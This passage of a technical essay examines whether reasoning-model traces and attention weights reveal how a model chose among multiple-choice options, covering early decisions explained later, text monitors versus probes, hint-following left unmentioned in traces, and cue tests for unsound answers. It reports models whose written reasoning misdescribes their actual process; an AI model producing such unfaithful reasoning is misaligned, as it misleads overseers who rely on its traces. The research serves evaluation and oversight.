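| The options are 20, 10, 5.0, 1.25 and 0.8 metres. | None | 10 | A |
| Speed multiplied by time gives 20, which is option A. | A | 10 | A |
| But that assumes the speed was 5 throughout, and it started at zero. | A | 13 | B |
| The area under the line is a triangle, so the answer is 10. | B | 13 | B |
| Option C is only the height of the line at the end. | C | 12 | B |
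| Option D is the slope, which is the acceleration. | D | 9 | B |
| Option E is the same division upside down. | E | 8 | B |
| Going back to A, it would need a constant speed. | A | 10 | B |
| Half of 4 times 5 is 10, so B is right. | B | 11 | B |

The model writes 33 words about option A, 23 when it first discusses the option and 10 when it returns to it later. It writes 24 about B, the correct answer (13 and then 11), 12 about C, 9 about D and 8 about E. The correct-option difference is 24 − (33 + 12 + 9 + 8) ÷ 4 = +8.5 words, but the chosen-option difference against the strongest rival is 24 − 33 = −9 words. The model reasoned soundly and answered correctly, even though it wrote the most about an option it rejected.

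A single trace is also a noisy measurement because a model that samples its words at random writes a different trace each time. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, compared the total length of traces with human response times on 160 questions. The correlation stabilized only after averaging 8 runs per question for DeepSeek-R1, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 19 for GPT-OSS-20B. Counts for single options are smaller than totals, so they probably need at least as many runs.

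### Why a high count can mean either thing

Suppose another model multiplies 5 by 4, spends 33 words defending the answer of 20 m and chooses A. Its count for A is the same as in the table, although the model in the table was refuting 20 m. A solver who works by elimination will usually spend most tokens on distractors, and more on a strong distractor than on a weak one. Gaze has the same problem, since Speirs and Sandlin's successful students looked as long at the tempting crossing point as at the right feature.

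With text, the evaluator can at least read whether a sentence supports an option or rejects it. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) offers a usable rule, written for judging traces in which a model looks for the best explanation of some facts. A sentence counts as an elimination if it gives a specific reason against an alternative or notes a conflict with the observed details, so "Option C is false" alone does not count. By this rule, the third sentence in the table eliminates A, and the eighth only repeats the same reason.

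Subtracting the words against an option from the words for it mainly reproduces the model's choice, as gaze bias does. In the invented trace, this signed count is +24 for B and −13 for A, which looks more sensible than the raw count. But a model that picked B by luck and then wrote a justification would also produce words for B and words against the rest. It is more informative to check whether the reasons against the distractors are specific and true, but the checker has to know the subject.

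A sentence that lists every option is neutral, so its words should not count toward any of them. If the evaluator divides the words among the options, longer options will get higher counts only because the model copied them out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes how reasoning models can often find the answer from the options alone, so some of the remaining text may not concern the question at all.

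### When the answer was already settled

In the invented trace, the provisional answer switches to B after the third sentence and stays there. The model wrote 63 of its 96 words after that point, including all 24 words about B. If those words only explain a decision the model had already made, they inflate the count for B even though they didn't contribute to the choice.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how common this is. After every sentence of a model's reasoning, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, then recorded the option with the highest probability. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two effort settings. Each multiple-choice question had the correct option and three wrong options sampled from a larger set.

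On 50% to 68% of these questions, depending on the model, the provisional answer never changed, so the model would have given the same letter without any written reasoning. When the answer changed at least once, 35% to 47% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change.

Those percentages understate the total, because they leave out the traces without a switch. This is clear from another task in the study, choosing a software tool, where Qwen3-4B kept its first answer 98% of the time but the reported share of later tokens is only 41%. If a trace without a switch counts as entirely later text, the average for Qwen3-4B on the multiple-choice questions is roughly:

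0.586 × 100% + 0.414 × 35.7% ≈ 73%

Sampling the distractors may have made early decisions easier, since it could leave out the strongest one. On mathematics problems without answer options, the answer stayed the same throughout only 8% to 31% of the time. Those problems also need more calculation, so the lack of options may not explain the low rate.

Models also change their provisional answers briefly. Datta and colleagues found about one to two flips per multiple-choice trace in which the model changed its answer for up to three sentences and then changed it back. To filter these out, they accepted a new answer only once it had held for several sentences in a row. If the rule required three sentences, the switch to B in the invented trace would be recorded at the fifth sentence. An evaluator who has the whole trace can correct the starting point to the third sentence, where the switch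 began.

### Thinking on the page or only appearing to

Forced answers show what a model would say if stopped, but not whether the text up to that point already gives its answer away. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared the two. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

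- a probe trained on the model's internal representations
- a forced answer
- a monitor, which was another language model that read only the text so far and could say that no answer was clear yet

They then measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's during the trace. A gap near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model reaches it. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. On the easier MMLU-Redux questions, the probe was accurate from the start and the monitor's accuracy caught up during the trace, while on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions both improved together. The gaps for GPT-OSS-120B differed less, at 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

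In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe had given option B a probability of over 90% before the first word, and that probability stayed steady throughout. Counting the tokens spent on each option would have made the trace look like a careful comparison of all four.

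However, the probe's prediction can change even after its confidence is high. On a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 favoured an answer that would have been right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had considered each option. At step 38, the model began discussing the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction shifted. An evaluator should therefore date the decision by the last lasting switch rather than the first moment of high confidence, although that switch can only be identified once the reasoning has ended.

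Boppana and colleagues also found that reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as frequent in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in the others). This suggests that these events often reflect real uncertainty. But they did not reliably occur close to a shift in the probe, so a "wait" in the text does not reliably show when the model's answer changed.

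Text after the last switch can still be useful. A student who works out 10 m and then checks it with another formula is reasoning soundly even if the answer stays the same, because the check could have exposed a mistake. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence on how often such checks matter. In runs that Qwen3-32B got right, 32% to 69% of the reasoning came after the correct answer first appeared. The paper's method discourages the model from starting another check once it has stated an answer. Over 528 problems, this removed 31% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

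A cruder method was to ban words such as "wait" and "however" everywhere. This lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 14 percentage points, though that is only about four of its 30 problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the only multiple-choice set tested, the score fell by 0.3 points. Most late checking therefore seems unnecessary, particularly when there are options to choose from, but some of it catches errors.

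The share of questions a model settles before it writes anything may grow as models improve. Boppana and colleagues used a probe to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 models from their reasoning traces. At the start of the trace, the probe was more accurate for the largest model than for the small ones. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. If stronger models do settle more questions before writing, we will learn less about how they chose by counting the reasoning spent on each option.

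### Sentences that look important and sentences that matter

A count per option gives every token the same weight. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace contributed to the answer. They cut the trace before and after the step, had the model finish it 50 times from each cut, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

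advantage of a step = *P*(same answer, continuing after the step) − *P*(same answer, continuing from before it)

Suppose that in the invented trace, 30% of the continuations end in B before the third sentence and 90% after it. The sentence then has an advantage of 0.6. It is about option A, but it is the reason the model chose B. This measure avoids the ambiguity of elimination because it records how a sentence changes the chance of each answer, not which option the sentence mentions. However, it takes a lot of computation, since even the nine-sentence trace needs about 500 continuations and real traces can have hundreds of steps.

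Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be at least 95% sure that it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. In mathematics answers from Qwen3-1.7B, with its extended thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps qualified. A step's text alone was a poor guide to whether it was consequential. In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected a mistake in its own work, in almost the same words. One of these steps changed nothing, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%.

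Du and colleagues also used language models to rate the steps. The best model scored one-ninth of the ceiling set by measurement noise. Models they trained specially for the task reached about half the ceiling on wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones, where an evaluator would most like to tell sound reasoning from luck.

A step can be necessary even if its advantage is low. If the model would have calculated the triangle's area no matter how the sentence began, that calculation has an advantage near zero, even though the answer depends on it. The measure identifies turning points, which a routine solution may not have.

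Du and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt can also remove the turning points. They gave the same small model, with thinking on, 100 stories and asked it to judge whether the narrator was in the wrong. A consequential step appeared in 58% of the ordinary traces but only 15% of the traces where the prompt hinted at an answer. The model followed the hint 95% of the time. It wrote out its reasoning in both cases, so the amount of text would not have revealed the hint.

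### How traces of right and wrong answers differ

Correct and incorrect reasoning traces differ on average. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of uncertainty in Qwen3-8B's internal representations while it reasoned about GPQA-Diamond and 500 mathematics problems. To build each feature, they had language models write pairs of stories, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. The feature was the difference between Qwen3-8B's average representations of the two kinds of story. They then divided each trace into 50 equal parts and tracked the features across them.

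Correct and incorrect traces began at similar levels of uncertainty. The correct ones stayed somewhat less uncertain and shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while the incorrect ones remained uncertain. The late shift resembles the end of the gaze recordings in Lindner and colleagues' study, when students looked more and more at the option they were about to choose, and it may likewise show a decision being confirmed. The wrong answers also presumably came from harder problems, and Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a reading can reflect a related concept rather than the one they named.

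Comparing attempts at the same problem controls better for difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did this for six open-weight reasoning models and also adjusted for trace length. On visual puzzles, failed traces had 0.43 more hedges, such as "wait" or "hmm", per 1,000 characters than correct ones. On a relational reasoning task, failed traces were more repetitive instead, though each model made only five to eight errors. *Shorthand for Thought* illustrates the pattern with one correct trace that has regular verification and one incorrect trace full of backtracking, but a single pair adds little evidence.

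Hedging is a weak basis for judging confidence. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 21,500 questions from five multiple-choice sets in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*. After each reasoning trace, they added "So, the answer is" and used the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence. They then looked for phrases that predicted it. In a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, "looking options" (the phrase with small words removed) predicted higher confidence but not higher accuracy. "Perhaps" also predicted higher confidence, while "double check" predicted lower confidence.

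To test whether the wording itself affects confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to it. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in most models. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy also fell, from 62% to 25%, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that the method works without a loss of performance. In Qwen 2.5, accuracy rose from 27% to 50%. The instruction evidently changed how these models solved the questions, so it can't isolate the effect of a few words. It is safer to conclude that tentative phrases have no fixed meaning, so an evaluator should not read "perhaps" as doubt.

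### Trace length, human response times and accuracy

Studies comparing written reasoning with human effort have mostly measured the reasoning's total length. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, and the models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that for DeepSeek-R1 this correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 between types, although the higher figure was calculated from only seven averages. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that trace length predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions.

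Part of such a correlation can come from reading, since longer questions take everyone longer. Arthur's study reduces this effect by using questions whose two options differed by at most one word and by adjusting for the length of the whole question. The 120 participants chose the better explanation of two events. After the adjustment, the correlation between response time and tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but wrote out its steps on request.

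Hu and Wang changed the effort setting of two GPT-OSS models and found that the match with human times stayed the same. They take this as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the setting barely changed the length of many traces, so the test was not demanding.

None of these four studies divided the tokens among the options, so they are more comparable to Klein and colleagues' finding on total time, which followed students' confidence much more than their success. Wang's comparison shows that people and models can spend longer on the same problems even when length relates differently to success. Models wrote more on the visual puzzles that took people longer. But people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. Results on an intuitive reasoning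 task pointed the same way. On the relational task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but not for the models in a joint analysis.

Other results also link long traces with errors. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports that on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 seconds when it was wrong. But writing less would not necessarily help. *Exstill* (2026) cites results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in which a higher effort setting raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports smaller gains for several models at high effort.

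These findings are compatible because a hard question produces both a longer trace and a higher risk of error, while extra effort on the same question can still improve the odds of a correct answer. To control for difficulty when counting the text spent on each option, an evaluator can run one model on the same question many times, then compare each option's share of the text when the model answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly.

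## Where the comparison with human reading fails

The same formulas can be applied to dwell times and attention weights, but very different processes produce them, which limits what we can infer from a high score for an option.

### One gaze and a thousand heads

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, point out that people recognise only a couple of words per fixation, so they have to move their eyes to read a line. While a reader is looking at one answer option, such as 20 m, they therefore can't spend that time reading another, such as 10 m.

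In a transformer, attention weights compete only within a single head. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and the 32 heads in each layer work at the same time. One head can give 20 m a weight of 0.7 while another in the same layer gives 10 m a weight of 0.7, without either affecting the other's weights. Heads also don't spend time on options, so a single pass has no equivalent of the total time students spent on the options, which tracked their confidence in Klein and colleagues' study.

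The order of a model's layers can resemble the order of human reading in what influences each stage, but this similarity does not concern how long each stage lasts. Zou and colleagues gave people a question, then a passage, and recorded how long they looked at each word. The length and frequency of a word affected first-pass reading and rereading about equally, while its relevance to the question mattered more in rereading. They found a similar division in three models related to BERT, an early transformer. Attention in the shallow layers depended on features of the words, and attention in the deep layers depended on relevance to the question, though only after the models had been trained on the task.

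Another reply is that most heads have little effect on the answer. If one head largely determines the choice, its attention is limited in the way that gaze is, because more weight on one option leaves less for the others. The measurement then depends on which heads researchers select, whereas an eye tracker has only one gaze to record.

### Going back to an earlier option

A student who reaches the last option can reread the first with the others in mind. In most language models, information flows only forwards, so what the model computes at option A can't depend on anything that comes after it.

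In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of reading questions. The models answered 69.3% correctly when the passage came before the question and options, but only 54.5% when it came after them, which was about as well as they did with no passage at all.

Ok and Lee considered two other explanations:

- The models might have seen fewer prompts with the passage last. But five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, and the gap was almost the same before and after instruction training.
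- The models might have forgotten the options by the end of the passage. But they could repeat the options correctly about 95% of the time, slightly more often than when the passage came first.

Model design mattered much more. The gap was only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder lets every token use information from every other. It was near zero in encoder-only models, but this is weak evidence because Ok and Lee liken those models to small ones that answered almost at random. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that also lets tokens use information from later ones, is a better comparison because it could do the task and still showed almost no gap.

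When they put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. This is lower than accuracy with the passage last, so some of the loss probably came from disrupting a pathway that the models normally rely on. They also inserted the options' representations from a passage-first run into a passage-last run, which raised accuracy by 6 points.

Attention readings from different prompt layouts are not comparable. Ok and Lee found that attention to the options fell from layer to layer when the passage came first and rose when it came last. A model could therefore seem to concentrate more on the options in one test than in another only because the tests put their passages in different places.

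However, a model can get a second reading if the prompt contains the text twice. The second copy of option A comes after the first copy of D, so the model can take D into account when it processes A again. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt for seven commercial models that answered without written reasoning. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. The gains were larger when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length alone does not explain the gains.

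Repeating all of a long prompt takes a lot of computation. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore appends only the tokens that are hardest to predict from their surroundings. In Ok and Lee's prompts that put the passage last, repeating only the options raised accuracy by 8.2 points. An evaluator who uses repetition should measure attention to the second copy, because it is closer to a student looking at the options again.

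Written reasoning has a similar effect, because its tokens come after the whole prompt. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Ok and Lee found that step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between the two orders from 11.8 points to 2.0 in Gemini 3 Flash. In the 21 smaller models the gap fell from 14.7 to 7.5, but answers given after reasoning were less accurate than direct answers in both orders. Ok and Lee scored the two kinds of answer differently, so it is hard to tell how much the reasoning helped.

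The difference from people is also smaller than it seems, because people don't always go back to the text. In one of Zou and colleagues' experiments, readers previewed a passage without knowing the question. They then saw the question and could reread the passage for up to 30 more seconds, but on average they used only about 2.4 seconds.

Knowing the question in advance also changes how people read. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded the gaze of 269 people as they read paragraphs. Those who saw the question first looked longer at the part that answered it, while those who saw it afterwards looked at that part slightly less than at the rest. The first group answered 86.9% of the questions correctly and the second 81.9%. Order therefore affects people's accuracy too, but much less than Ok and Lee found in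 models.

### When attention carries out a choice already made

Suppose a head near the middle of a model puts most of its attention on the answer option "10 m", and the model chooses that option. The head may have compared the options, or it may have passed on a preference already formed in earlier layers.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasive appeals change a model's answers to 489 factual questions, each with four options. The questions came from an existing dataset, which pairs each one with nine short appeals to logic, credibility or emotion, all supporting the same wrong answer. The model saw either an appeal or a neutral sentence before the options. Llama 3 8B answered 302 questions correctly after the neutral sentence, but the appeals changed its answer to a wrong one 46.7% of the time.

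Sun and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible. They replaced one attention head's output on the persuasive prompt with its output on the neutral prompt. Patching most heads made almost no difference, but in Llama, patching one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 47.3 percentage points.

They then restored only the head's attention pattern and left the information at each position as it was in the persuasive run. This raised the correct option's probability by 42.1 percentage points, so most of the head's effect came from where it attended. Results were similar in the other three models, although Qwen3 had two important heads.

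| Model | Restoring the head's whole output | Restoring only its attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.3 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7 points | 56.9 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 36.4 points | 27.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B, first head | 28.4 points | 19.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B, second head | 36.1 points | 28.2 points |

These averages cover only cases in which the appeal succeeded and the model clearly preferred one option both before and after it. For Llama, that left 277 pairs of prompts from 64 questions. The averages therefore describe how persuasion works when it succeeds and don't measure how much attention matters on an ordinary question.

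The components that Sun and colleagues call decision heads mostly pass on a choice that earlier parts of the model have made. Each option's tokens already encode which option they belong to, and the decision head copies this information from whichever option it attends to. Its attention depends largely on a single feature of the option tokens, which works roughly like a score. Earlier heads, which attend to keywords in the appeal, raise or lower this score.

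Sun and colleagues also directly raised the score by a large amount for each option in turn. Llama then chose the boosted option 55.7% of the time and Gemma 75.9%, compared with the 25% expected if the change had no effect. Attention in these heads is therefore a cause of the answer, whereas none of the eye-tracking studies established that gaze is. But the tokens these heads attend to already contain the ranking of the options, which fits Wong and colleagues' finding that a model can select an option before it reaches the end of the prompt.

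The same heads also operate when a change of answer is justified. Sun and colleagues gave the models ambiguous stories for which the correct answer was that nobody could tell, then versions with enough evidence to settle the question. Inserting the Llama head's output from the version with evidence into the ambiguous one was enough to produce the answer that the evidence supported in 44.6% of cases. The figure was 47.4% for Gemma, but only 6.0% and 1.4% for the two Qwen heads.

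When a decision head attends strongly to 10 m, its attention shows which option the model favours, but not why. The attention pattern could be the same whether the model had worked out the area of the triangle or a user had insisted on 10 m before listing the options.

Earlier signals might distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the inputs that the decision heads use to calculate their attention, and these could largely tell correct options from those that an appeal had promoted. They also trained a small correction to the heads' attention, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and preserved at least 95% of the correct decisions on neutral prompts. However, they trained the correction on examples of these appeals, so it may detect this kind of persuasion but not other unsound reasons for choosing an option.

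### When attention is right and the answer is wrong

A language model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. Gong (2026) shows this in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* with the N-back task, a standard memory test for people. The test taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. In a 2-back test, the final "t" in "k, t, r, t" is a match. In "t, k, r, t" it is a lure, because the earlier "t" is three places back.

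Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Like people, the models did worse as *N* increased and made most of their false alarms on lures. In the 2-back test, a typical model wrongly reported a match on 79% of lures one place away from the target and 4% of other non-matching letters.

The model might make such errors because it attends to the wrong letter, or because it attends to the right one but confuses its content with that of other letters. To distinguish between these explanations, Gong identified the five most important heads in each model and compared their attention to the target's line with their attention to the lines just before and after it.

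When the models missed a true match, these heads were off target only 16%, 7% and 8% of the time for *N* = 2, 3 and 4. When the models answered a match correctly, the heads were on target 88% to 91% of the time. The heads therefore attended to the target about as often on misses as on correct answers, so the location of their attention was almost no help in predicting a miss.

When the model answered wrongly despite attending to the target, either the attention heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right answer but later layers did not preserve that signal.

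On 91% to 96% of lure errors, by contrast, a line next to the target, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target. Gong argues that this is expected if the heads search for the current letter, since on these trials that letter is at the lure. The mistake was to treat the lure as a match. To use attention to the lure as a warning sign, an evaluator would have to show that it is less common when the model correctly rejects the lure.

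Gong then tested both explanations by changing the models. The measure of success was sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose a model recognises 80% of matches and wrongly reports a match on 25% of other letters. Its sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.67) ≈ 1.52. If false alarms fall to 10% and hits stay at 80%, sensitivity rises to about 2.12.

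Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised sensitivity by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter stood at each non-target position raised it by 0.60. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms, as in the example. Removing the same amount of unrelated information did not help.

A concept test could produce the same kind of error. A model might attend mainly to the correct option, 10 m, but answer wrongly because information from 20 m still affects its answer. Its correct-option difference would then be positive despite the wrong answer. Similarly, Eve in Kekule and colleagues' study looked longest at the correct option but chose another.

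The N-back task is much simpler than a physics question, however, and Gong's results may not hold for larger models. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered sensitivity by about 1.6 in the smallest models but by only 0.21 in the largest. Studying a few heads may therefore reveal less about how larger models reach an answer.

### Direct comparisons of gaze and attention

If attention worked like gaze, models with more human-like attention might also answer better. An early test gave mixed results. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the gaze of 23 people as they read film plots and answered questions about them. They compared this gaze with word-level attention in two older kinds of neural network, LSTMs and CNNs, and in XLNet, a transformer.

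For each of 32 plots, researchers measured how far a model's attention differed from human gaze and how many of nine versions of the model answered correctly. The correlation between the two measures was −0.73 for the LSTMs and −0.72 for the CNNs, so more human-like attention went with more correct answers. For XLNet, the most accurate of the three, the correlation was −0.16 and not significant.

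The contrast is weaker than it looks. Sood and colleagues chose half the plots because most of the LSTMs and CNNs failed on them, and half because most succeeded. But the XLNet models answered almost everything correctly, so there was little variation in their accuracy from which to detect a correlation.

Sood and colleagues took XLNet's attention from its last layer, which may also have affected their result. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022) reports that average attention in BERT's last layer had little or no correlation with gaze. Attention flow, which follows information through all the layers, matched gaze much better. It did better than an established model of eye movements on one of the two reading tasks and worse on the other.

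Zou and colleagues used all 144 attention weights that their models gave each word, one for each of 12 heads in 12 layers. A regression on these weights predicted human reading times with an accuracy of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for matching words in the passage to the question. After they removed the effects of word features, page layout and relevance to the question, the accuracy was still about 0.2. But a regression can give each head whatever coefficient best fits the gaze data, so the result shows that attention contains information about reading times, not that an average over heads would resemble gaze.

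BERT and its relatives also use later words when processing each word, which most current language models do not. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, studied more recent models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used attention from each word to earlier ones to predict when 52 readers would move their eyes back, which is a sensible comparison because both involve returning to earlier text. In two of three pairs, a model trained on images as well as text predicted these movements slightly better than its text-only counterpart, even though neither received images during the test.

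The wider evidence is mixed. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, reports that patterns of agreement between models and human readers differed across studies that used different layers and measures. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which presents new eye-tracking data, notes that results also varied in earlier studies that matched the model's task to the human one.

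Newer models can agree with human gaze without being trained on it, as *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports for people looking at images with a particular goal. But agreeing with gaze is separate from answering correctly, as Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*. They recorded people answering questions about charts, counting objects and searching images. They then trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to name image locations as it reasoned, and measured how well those locations predicted where people looked. A score of zero means the locations predicted gaze no better than spreading the prediction evenly over the image.

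| Training examples based on | Accuracy | Agreement with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze data | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Gaze from unrelated examples | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Every human fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| Human gaze as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 |

Training on every fixation gave the closest agreement with people, but it gave the same accuracy as training on gaze from unrelated examples. Using gaze as an optional guide worked better, but only slightly better than using no gaze. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models in the first and last rows were both 68.8% accurate, although the gaze-guided one agreed more closely with people. These results concern the locations that the model writes down, which may differ from where its attention heads attend.

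### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have also argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output, regardless of how closely they resemble human gaze. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. They also found that the weights often differed from other measures of each word's importance.

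Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative attention weights separately for each prediction, which does not show that a trained model would produce such weights consistently. Both papers mainly studied older networks with a single attention layer, so neither settles whether attention weights explain the predictions of a model with a thousand attention heads.

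Patching experiments make it easier to tell whether a particular head's attention pattern helps explain a model's answer. If changing only that pattern changes the answer, the pattern is part of the explanation. By this test, Sun and colleagues' decision heads help explain which option the model gives. Explaining why the model preferred that option requires looking earlier, at how it forms the scores that direct the heads. In Gong's study, sharper attention barely improved the answers, so explaining the errors also requires looking at what happens to the information after the heads retrieve it.

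### What remains useful

Some of these problems also apply to gaze. Sarch and colleagues note that a fixation may mean that someone is identifying an object, inspecting it, rejecting it, checking a conclusion or returning to something they have already seen. Some fixations also make up for limited memory. Participants in their study could mark objects they had already counted, which reduced the need to remember them. A model that keeps the whole prompt available needs to return to it less, so copying human gaze in full could add steps the model doesn't need.

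A measure also doesn't have to resemble gaze to detect errors. Gong trained a simple classifier to tell true matches from lures using the models' internal representations. In the 2-back test, it correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches. The representations contained the information needed to identify these lures, but the models' answers did not reflect it. The classifier measures neither time nor attention, yet it detected these errors far better than the location of attention detected misses. It needed training examples with known answers, just as setting a cut-off for dwell time requires recordings from students whose answers have been marked.

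## How to test whether a trace detects unsound reasoning

To test whether a measure detects unsound reasoning, an evaluator needs a set of correct answers and must already know what the model based each one on. This applies to attention, layer readings and counts of written reasoning. The evaluator can find out what an answer was based on by changing the question and seeing how this affects the model's answer.

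### Creating answers with a known basis

The table applies four useful changes to the kinematics item, where a straight line rises from 0 to 5 metres per second in 4 seconds and the correct answer is 10 m.

| Change | On the kinematics item | Sign that the original answer was unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the question | Show only the five options | The model picks 10 m for a reason unrelated to motion |
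| Add a cue | Write that a professor thinks the answer is 10 m | The model answers 10 m with the cue but not without it |
| Reorder the options | Move 10 m from B to D | The model still answers B |
| Change a number | Start the line at 5 metres per second instead of 0 | The model still answers 10 m |

The last change makes the graph flat, so the right answer becomes 4 × 5 = 20 m while the options stay the same. A model that works out the area answers 10 m for the sloping graph and 20 m for the flat one. A model that has memorised the item, or halves every product, answers 10 m twice. The reverse change, from a flat graph to a sloping one, detects a solver who multiplies on any graph.

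A cue can point to a wrong option or to the right one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a prefix saying that a Stanford professor favours a randomly chosen option that the model had not picked, and counts only the cases in which the model switches to that option. These switches mostly produce wrong answers when the model was right to begin with. To produce unsound correct answers, the cue has to point to the right option on questions that the model otherwise gets wrong. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) class an answer as a shortcut if it is right with the hint and wrong without it.

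One run with the cue and one without are not enough to show that the model needed the cue to answer correctly. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected answers that went from wrong to right after a hint that the reasoning never mentioned. When they ran the same questions once more without the hint, the models solved 59% of them. An evaluator could run each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it, and label an answer unsound only if the model is right at least eight times with the cue and at most twice without it.

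The sound answers used for comparison should come from prompts with the same kind of cue, on questions that the model reliably solves without help. Otherwise, a measure could score well just by detecting the cue. The questions behind the sound and unsound answers will still differ in difficulty. In Angdembay and colleagues' set, a classifier given only the question could partly distinguish the two groups, with an area under the curve of about 0.65.

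The written reasoning is a poor substitute for these comparisons. A model may mention a hint only to check or reject it, so *Lie to Me* (2026) counts a hint only if it was a reason for choosing the answer. A model can also misdescribe a method that works by more than luck. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 36 + 59 partly with something like a lookup table, but then described carrying digits.

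### Answering from the options alone

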